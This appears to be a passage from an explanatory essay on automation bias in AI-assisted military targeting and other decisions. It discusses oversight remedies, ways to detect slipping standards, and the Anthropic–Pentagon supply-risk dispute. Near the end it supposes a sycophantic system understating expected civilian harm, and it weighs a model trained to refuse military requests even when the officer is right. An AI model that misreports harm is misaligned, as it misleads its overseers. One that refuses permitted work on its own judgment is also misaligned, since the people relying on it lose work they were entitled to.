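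None of the three measures clearly worked better than the others. Participants found the system more complex with forcing, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking got most of the benefit.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias. It also mentions "alert fatigue", in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

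Whether people form their own view before or after seeing an AI's advice seems to matter. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, where people assessed a defendant's guilt, wrong AI advice had more influence when they saw it before forming their own view. But people who judge first may cling to their answer when the AI disagrees, and may stop checking it when the AI agrees.

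Recording a first judgment doesn't eliminate the AI's influence, especially when people are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. When the AI's figure was ten points higher, their final estimate was about 4.1 points higher, or 4.8 under time pressure. The weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50 under time pressure, which was almost the same as the weight they gave the AI's figure.

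Recording an operator's first judgment also shows whether the software's recommendation changed the decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of workers' concerns about how using AI makes them look, collected a first choice from each worker for this reason. Without that record, an employer who sees an officer agree with the software can't tell whether she deferred to it or would have reached the same decision alone. However, workers who know that their employer is counting how often they change their answers may stick to a bad first answer to avoid looking dependent.

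### Why explanations often disappoint

Explaining why the software chose a target may not help the officer judge that choice independently, though it seems like a gentler remedy. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often fail to improve decisions and can increase misplaced trust. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable, and they may find a longer one more plausible just because it is long.

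Romeo and Conti conclude that getting people to verify the AI's advice is more promising. In a hiring study they describe, 93 participants used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. Those who had heard that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly. Participants spent less time checking when the dashboard combined everything into one score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were not significantly worse.

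Explanations can help if they make the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking a marked route through a maze, for example, is easier than finding one. For an officer checking a suspected launcher, a link to the frame in which the launcher is visible is more useful than the sentence "vehicle type and movement match known launchers".

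Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain mathematically why effort matters. Let *a* be the officer's chance of being right if she works the case out herself, and *b* the software's. She gains *g* from a right answer, loses *l* from a wrong one, and spends effort *e* if she works it out. If she weighs only these, she accepts the software's answer when

*b* ≥ *a* − *e* / (*g* + *l*)

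If *a* is 90%, *g* and *l* are both 1, and *e* is 0.2, she defers to any software that is right at least 80% of the time. She may do so even when she knows her own judgment is better, because using it isn't worth the effort to her. The formula includes only her own stakes, so a wrongful strike that kills a family but has no consequences for her does not make her check.

An employer can remove this incentive by paying a bonus of *e*/*a*, here about 0.22, for each right answer she reaches independently. Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people who sorted 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for each right answer. Another earned three pence, plus three more if they reached the right answer independently. A third earned three pence, plus six more for a right independent answer on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance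 and improved results. The bonus available on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money.

An employer could reduce *e* by giving officers more time for cases in which the software is unsure, but paying them by the target would be a bad idea. Giving them more time in this way requires calibrated confidence, meaning that the software is right in about 90% of the cases in which it reports 90% confidence. Just displaying the figure may achieve little. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, and the results were not significantly better than with an explanation alone. Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which cases deserve extra work.

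### Telling people to check

Telling people to verify is much easier than redesigning their work, but it may not be effective. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students monitored simulated flights alone or in pairs. An automated aid gave instructions on when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted what the gauges or map showed.

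Participants with ordinary training followed an average of 3.8 of the six bad instructions. The average was 3.3 among those ordered to verify every instruction, which was not a reliable improvement. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either. Training that explained the two kinds of automation error reduced the average to 2.6, but it didn't help people notice events that the aid had missed.

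This doesn't contradict Romeo and Conti. An officer who is ordered to check can still skip the check when she is busy, but if the software withholds its recommendation until she has marked the buildings near the target, she has to look at least once.

Tesla's attempt to keep drivers attentive shows the limits of warnings outside the laboratory. As Kahn and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, the company recalled two million cars in December 2023 to update their steering software. The update made alerts more prominent and could eventually suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But drivers could ignore safety features in the update, and four months later US regulators began investigating both the steering software and the update.

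### A critic, human or artificial

A critic can raise objections that an officer missed. Companies sometimes appoint a colleague as devil's advocate, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue convincingly for views they don't hold. Constant opposition can also strain relations within a team. In another study the paper cites, an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions. Researchers could check whether those predictions were right, unlike a judgment about how many bystanders it is acceptable to harm to hit a target.

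An AI critic should argue against whichever decision the officer is leaning towards, using evidence that she can open and inspect. If it always argued for refusing a strike, it would soon become easy to ignore. It should also run on a different model from the targeting software, since a copy of the same model might repeat the same mistake.

Romeo and Conti describe an alternative in which the software gives no verdict but shows similar past cases, some that support the person's first assessment and some that contradict it. If an officer thinks she sees a launcher, the software would show her three confirmed launchers and three water tankers that earlier officers had mistaken for launchers, and she would still have to make the comparison herself.

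AI tools could counter flattery by describing how the other person in a quarrel sees the dispute. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could make people more willing to apologise. But participants preferred the flattering chatbot, so many people might stop using an assistant that kept raising the other person's view.

People may accept disagreement more easily from an adviser that shares their values. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants more often chose an adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision than one that recommended their favoured decision for reasons they didn't share. The difference was about 10 percentage points. Participants only said whom they would ask, so the result doesn't show that they would take the advice. An assistant could, for example, start from a manager's stated belief in fairness and then ask how her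 colleague would describe the meeting. *AI Watchdog* reports that no known study has tested whether forcing functions protect against manipulation in long conversations with AI, where an assistant has many chances to wear down a person's judgment.

### Having to explain a decision

The simplest way to try to restore operators' sense of responsibility is to have them give the machine explicit instructions instead of open goals. In the dice experiments, people who wrote rules for the machine were far more honest than those who set a dial, though less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves. A lender could therefore require a manager to list which facts about an applicant the software may use, and to sign the list. The manager can't foresee every case, so this would probably reduce evasion of responsibility without ending it.

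Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates the target or recommends lethal force. This would stop people in the chain from each assuming that someone else had checked. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, which gives some reason for that worry. But the second student also had to work on a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more errors.

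Naming someone may change little unless she also expects to explain herself. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being ready to explain what one did. Experiments on accountability have had mixed results:

- Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), whose work Wilkins summarises, found that accountability reduced errors of both omission and commission.
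- In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable.
- Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, though conscientious pilots may simply do both.

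Professional pilots are already accountable for their flying, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little, whereas students in a laboratory are normally accountable to nobody. If this explains the difference between the two groups, accountability would help most in jobs where people currently approve the software's output and never hear about it again.

Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, but their review covered only studies from 2015 onwards, which excluded the 2000 experiment. They rely partly on the hiring study, in which stressing participants' responsibility had no significant effect, but reminding people that they are responsible is a weaker measure than telling them that a reviewer will ask for their reasons.

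Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people learn before they decide that they will be held accountable, and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's views can prepare an argument it will like. *Do the Right Thing* describes a related problem among managers, who may respond to a demand for justification by favouring the decision-making style their own group prefers. An officer who has to justify herself to a commander known to want more strikes may become less independent.

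Wilkins also tested whether accountability works with no authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the other half had heard that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but this may have come from knowing that someone was keeping a record rather than from expecting an interview. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

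### Returning the outcome to the person who approved it

Before an officer decides on a strike, the military could show her who is likely to be near the target. Afterwards, it could tell her what the strike did, so that she can learn from any mistakes. If software gives her a figure for a target's military value, it should show the expected harm to bystanders just as prominently, because a figure for only one side of a decision may distort the decision, as the loan scores may have done.

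If mistakes are rare, an officer who approves strikes may be misled by feedback on her own decisions alone. If 4% of the strikes she approves hit the wrong people, she has a 36% chance of approving 25 in a row without a mistake, and she might conclude that she is unusually careful. She would learn more from the results of her whole unit, including any later evidence about targets that officers refused to strike. Without that evidence, she would hear about wrongful strikes but never about refusals that let an attacker escape, and might become too cautious.

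Telling an officer the outcome of a strike could cause her moral injury, since strikes that hit someone by mistake especially troubled drone crews. Withholding the outcome would spare her some of that distress, but it would put the people near her next target at risk.

How an officer learns of a mistake may matter. High-definition video didn't change the crews' emotional reactions, so withholding footage may protect her less than one would expect. Negative emotions were less common in squadrons that usually socialised after a strike. Those squadrons may have differed in other ways, but the finding is a reason to give her the news in person and among colleagues. Moral injury was linked to feeling responsible, so an investigator could also tell her whether she could have caught the mistake. Otherwise she may suffer needlessly by blaming herself for a false record that nobody in her position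 could have detected.

No experiment described so far has tested this kind of feedback on people who approve targets selected by software. A cautious employer could test it first on benefits decisions. Caseworkers who approve an AI's recommendation to stop a payment could hear how each appeal ended, and researchers could compare their later decisions with those of caseworkers who weren't told.

### Working without the tool

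The colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether regular practice without AI prevents loss of skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those examinations was still lower than before. If AI caused the decline, working without AI nearly half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors, who also kept working without AI some of the time, showed no such decline.

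Practice may need feedback to be useful. An officer could spend an hour a week reviewing old footage with the software's labels removed, and then learn what investigators found. Using old cases puts nobody at risk, and her scores would show a decline in her judgment before it affected a live case. Some cases should contain hazards that the software doesn't mark, such as a funeral or a school that has opened in a former barracks.

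An operator who records her judgment before seeing the software's also gets daily practice. The practice would be useless if she began entering quick guesses because she knew the software's answer would follow, so her employer should occasionally compare her first judgments with the outcomes.

### One strike approval

The procedure below applies these remedies together to a single target. It includes a complication from a hypothetical case by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in which a target is about to move and the only weapon available in time has a larger blast.

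1. Before the shift, the commander writes down how certain an officer must be and how many bystanders she may put at risk. The software has no setting for "more targets". The officer knows that a reviewer from outside the unit will ask her to explain a few decisions, which may be approvals or refusals.
2. The officer sees the footage without boxes or labels. She marks a vehicle under a tarpaulin and an occupied house, and writes that she is 85% sure the vehicle is a rocket launcher.
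3. The software reveals its own answer, a launcher with 96% confidence, and the evidence behind it. One item is a satellite image, with its date displayed. It is 14 months old.
4. A separate AI gives the best case against striking. It points out that the software relied on the same footage as the officer, and shows her a water tanker that looked much the same under a tarpaulin.
5. The officer asks for a new image. Before it arrives, the software warns that the vehicle is about to leave and proposes the larger weapon. Because the expected harm has changed, the software treats this as a new decision and sends her back to the commander's written limits.
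6. She refuses, and gives her reason in a sentence. Approving would have required a sentence too, so neither choice is less work.
7. A week later, she and her colleagues hear what investigators have learned about the vehicle.

The fourth step could easily decide the case. The officer's reading and the software's are not independent, because both come from the same blurred footage. If the software adds nothing that she hasn't already seen, a matching result should barely raise her confidence. But if she started from even odds and treated her 85% and the software's 96% as independent, she would be more than 99% sure, well above the 95.2% threshold in the first section.

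### Where the remedies conflict

An explanation that overcomes algorithm aversion can also cause automation bias. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, ten of them wrong, and a distrustful officer approves 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises her approval rate to 90% for both, while an explanation she can check raises it to 90% for the right ones and lowers it to 30% for the wrong ones.

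| | Legitimate strikes approved | Wrongful strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 | 6 |
| Persuasive explanation | 81 | 9 |
| Explanation she can check | 81 | 3 |

Approvals total 90 with the persuasive explanation and 84 with the other, so an employer who counted only approvals could hardly tell the two explanations apart. The Israeli experiment's result on fuller information has the same limitation.

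Accountability and the officer's wellbeing can also conflict. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but drone personnel who felt responsible for harm reported more moral injury. An employer who strengthens officers' sense of responsibility should expect more distress, and should give them time to check and the authority to refuse. Otherwise they would feel guilty about harm they had little power to prevent.

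Nearly every remedy takes time. If a remedy takes 15 minutes per target, an officer can review 32 targets in an eight-hour shift. Software that produces 50 a day, as in Shereshevsky's example, would leave 18 unreviewed.

The commander could save time by using the full procedure only when the software is unsure. Suppose the software is highly confident about 40 of the 50 targets and wrong about 1% of them, but unsure about the other ten and wrong about 20% of those. Reviewing only those ten would cover two of the 2.4 errors expected each day. The remaining 0.4 a day would add up to 146 a year, including those in which an old record had made the software confidently wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review every AI-generated target carefully. The commander would then need a second officer or have to leave 18 targets alone each day, which would bring back some of the scarcity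 that used to limit strikes.

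## How can institutions detect and correct slipping standards?

An officer who writes down her own judgment before she sees the software's is safer from its influence on that target, but her standards may still change over time. If a year of approvals has made her more willing to strike next to occupied houses, her first judgment will already reflect that. She may not notice the change herself, just as people who saw a risk score in Green and Chen's loan experiment seem to have become more cautious without noticing. Someone else therefore has to compare her decisions with a standard that hasn't changed with hers.

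### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports already use an external check on their security staff. X-ray machines at many airports add stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was one of the fakes. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so the fakes also keep screeners in practice. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many fakes.

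*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, tested whether screeners' scores on fake threat images predict how well they catch real prohibited items. The study used 1.2 million results on the fakes from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the X-ray machines. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. When a screener's score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching a real item were about 1.5 times as high. The fakes evidently measured a real ability, although screeners did better on them than on the covert tests. The paper also cites an earlier study that found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

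The average score on the fakes rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners improved or came to recognise the images. Similarly, an army that kept testing its officers with the same footage of a funeral might conclude that their standards were rising when they had only learned the test.

The equivalent for the officer would be an occasional old case on her list whose correct answer investigators have already established. The system would have to stop the case before it reached a weapon. The test cases should include legitimate targets as well as wrong ones, or an officer who refused every strike would get a perfect score. The airport's records showed whether screeners caught the fakes but not how often they raised false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would also have had a perfect score.

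### Comparing her with the past

Investigators can establish whether a vehicle was a rocket launcher, but not how many bystanders it was acceptable to endanger to hit it. For questions like this, the army needs a record of what officers used to accept. Before receiving the software, officers would judge a set of written cases that stated the odds and the expected harm. The army would lock away the cases and answers, and later give the officers similar cases they hadn't seen.

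An institution could also ask reviewers who don't use the tool to check approvals from January and June, in random order and without dates, so that any change in the reviewers' own standards would affect both months equally. Suppose they agree with 95% of January's approvals and 85% of June's. Either the officers' standards slipped or June's cases were harder, and the test cases would help to show which. Some disagreement is normal, because reviewers may lack information that only the software provides, but growing disagreement is a warning sign.

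### How many test cases it takes

Suppose officers wrongly approve 4% of the wrong targets among the test cases, and their commander wants to know if that rises to 9%. Let *p*₁ be the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The number of wrong targets needed in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 4% to 9%, the formula gives about 380. The table shows how much that number depends on the size of the change and on what the commander already knows.

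| Rise in wrongful approvals | Comparison | Wrong targets needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 20% | One period with another | about 60 |
| 4% to 9% | One period with another | about 380 |
| 4% to 9% | One period with a precisely known baseline | about 160 |
| 4% to 5% | One period with another | about 6,700 |

The last row shows why the baseline has to stay fixed. If the rate rose by one point a month, a commander who compared each month with the one before would probably never notice, even after the rate had more than doubled. Comparing each month with the original 4% would make the rise obvious within months.

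Units are much easier to monitor than individuals. If an officer reviews 50 targets a day and 3% of them are wrong targets planted as tests, she sees 1.5 tests a day and needs about 250 working days to get through 380. A unit of 20 officers needs about 13 days. This assumes that the officers' answers are independent. If one convincing fake fools the whole unit, the commander learns little more from its 20 mistakes than from one, so the unit needs more test cases and more varied ones.

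The airport data point the same way. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. By the formula, 200 images would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger had already advised airports to pool many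 results before judging a person.

A unit's average can hide one officer's decline, though. If one of the 20 members goes from approving 4% of wrong targets to approving half of them, the unit's rate rises only to 6.3%, and a test with 380 cases has about a 30% chance of detecting that rise. But she would have approved nine or ten of her own 19 test cases, where one would be normal. A commander who checks each officer's results can therefore spot a severe decline quickly, though a slight one may go undetected for a year.

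### What to do when the rate rises

A unit that takes such a test every month will have a false alarm about once every 20 months even if nothing changes. An alarm should lead to a second, larger test before anyone loses a job or a promotion.

If the rise is real, the cases that officers got wrong suggest whether they need practice with unlabelled footage or a procedure that makes them commit to a view first. Neither will help much if officers also approve written cases that state the odds and mention the houses, and that they would have refused a year earlier. The commander would then have to restate the limits, explain past cases that went wrong, and perhaps move people to other work. She may be the cause if she has been praising high strike counts, so there is reason to send the results to someone above her as well.

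### A second pair of eyes

Some institutions rotate their staff. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes as they work. That rule is meant to prevent lapses of attention. Slipping standards would call for longer breaks, such as three months away from the software each year. The army could also use the break to test whether the software's effect on the officer persists, by checking whether her answers to test cases return to her old standard. But the breaks would take experienced people away from the work, and newcomers might copy the habits of the unit they join.

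Requiring two people to approve each strike may add little safety if both rely on the same software. Suppose each of two officers approves 10% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of those targets. But suppose that on 8% of wrong targets, the software's label is so convincing that both officers accept it, and on the other 92%, each independently makes a mistake about 2.2% of the time. Each officer still approves 10% of wrong targets, but now both approve just over 8%, so the second review doubles the work and removes only about a fifth of the errors.

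A second reviewer would help more if she saw the footage without the label and didn't know what her colleague had decided. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, but both students in each pair used the same aid.

Independent reviewers need a record of what happened. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping logs and a readable version of the AI's reasoning, so that an auditor can reconstruct how a target reached the officer. They also suggest the Pentagon could require suppliers to make that reasoning faithful, because a written explanation may not match what led the system to its answer. The log should also record the software version. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a rise in wrongful approvals can't tell whether the officers or the software changed. Reviewers should examine a random sample of decisions, including refusals. If they look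 only at strikes that caused a scandal, they will miss a slow change in ordinary ones.

Colleagues may notice a change before it shows up in any statistics, but they have to be willing to report it. Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, argues that questioning assumptions and groupthink becomes more important as governments use more decision-support systems. Heng also suggests education, internal audit trails, and partnerships between agencies and with allied intelligence services, but proposes questions for research rather than testing these measures. An ally's analysts could be a better check than a second officer in the same room if they use their own sources and software.

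To protect dissent, an institution would at least need to let officers report concerns outside their chain of command and keep refusals from counting against their promotion. Complaint counts are a poor measure of whether this works, because a unit with no complaints may have no problems or may have frightened staff. A commander's superior could find out by planting a test case that clearly breaks the written limits and seeing whether anyone objects. Interviewing people who leave would also help, in case the most reluctant officers are the ones leaving.

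### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan or benefit applications, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency and can disregard or reverse the output. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. Governments can waive this verification rule for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

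Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will eventually apply to a lending manager's work, but not to an officer's use of purely military systems, which the Act exempts.

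The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. They attribute this gap to the mistaken presumption that such software preserves human judgment because it doesn't fire anything. They would extend the directive to these systems and require a legal review of each.

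International texts are broader but weaker. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias, but it isn't legally binding. A provisional text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, tells states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It is the only one of the four texts that calls for detecting the bias in practice. But it was a draft about autonomous weapons, and "as much as possible" lets each army decide how much effort to put into detection.

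Training has some value, but students in Skitka's experiment who learned about automation errors still followed more than 40% of the bad instructions. A government could meet most of these requirements with a training course and never find out whether its officers' decisions had changed.

### Can a human in the loop make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, thinks requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. An agency can then defend a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person takes the blame when it fails. Green would require the agency to justify the tool before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned,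 and to let the public review the justification.

The experiments on automation bias partly support Green. In Buçinca's study of meals, people who saw wrong suggestions from the AI did far worse than people who had no AI. An agency would have been wrong to rely on those people to catch the AI's errors. West Point cadets, however, rarely gave up a right answer because of bad advice. Whether people can oversee a tool seems to depend on the tool and the task. This supports Green's demand for evidence in each case, but not an assumption that oversight always fails.

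Other legal scholars see more use for human overseers. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in such systems can do more than correct errors. For example, they can slow a process down or take responsibility for it. The three want lawmakers to state which purpose they intend and design the job around it. Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions around distrust of them, much as democracies do with officials. Green could answer that a bad process is still bad when it is slowed down, and that an officer who can't detect errors is responsible only in that she will be punished for them.

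Test cases could supply the evidence that Green asks for, but they could also make a bad tool look legitimate. An agency that plants only obvious errors will get excellent scores and can show them to its critics. To prevent this, outsiders should choose the cases, and the agency should announce in advance the score below which it will withdraw the tool.

### Limits on strikes that use AI

Some limits would apply whatever the officer thinks. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule of proportionality, the law's ban on excessive harm to civilians, to counter the loss of restraint that comes with longer target lists. Under one version, the law would presume a strike illegal if AI had helped to choose the target and the harm to civilians exceeded a fixed numerical limit. Under another, armies could carry out AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets.

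A hypothetical army shows how the two versions differ. Its software proposes 1,000 strikes:

- 800 with an average of 0.25 expected civilian deaths each, or 200 in total
- 150 with two each, or 300
- 50 with ten each, or 500

A limit of five deaths per strike would rule out only 50 of the 1,000 strikes but prevent half of the 1,000 expected deaths. If the software then found 2,000 more targets of the first kind, however, expected deaths would return to 1,000 even with every strike within the limit. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would also limit the number of strikes, unless commanders began to call ordinary fighters high-value.

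Shereshevsky acknowledges that it would be hard to define a high-value target, and that the enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. An army could also avoid the rule by having an analyst enter the software's suggestion by hand, so the law would have to count this as AI assistance. Applying the fixed number also requires an estimate of civilian harm, which may come from the same software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a sycophantic system might understate expected harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Investigators would have to compare the estimates with the harm they found after the strikes.

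### Limits set by the supplier

The company that makes an AI can also restrict what customers do with it. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic still refused, and he applied the label under two laws.

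Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply decline to buy the model.

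The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations, and it feared that an overly constrained model might shut down during one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo that cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. From outside the government, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the military.

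In August 2026 the California court set aside one of the two labels, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the company had no back door into its deployed models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, under a broader law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority reasoned that even without a back door, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would face the same threat.

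On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Whichever side wins, limits like Anthropic's would do little about an officer's slipping standards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. An officer who approves each strike after a few seconds isn't conducting autonomous warfare in the usual sense, so the Pentagon could honour both restrictions while her standards collapsed. If one supplier insisted on stricter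 terms, the Pentagon could turn to a competitor, as Hegseth told Anthropic it could.

A supplier could instead train its model to refuse certain requests. The model would still refuse them if the officer's standards had slipped, but it would also refuse when she was right and it was wrong, and soldiers could die as a result. This would also give the company's executives, whose own standards can slip, a say in when an army may use force.
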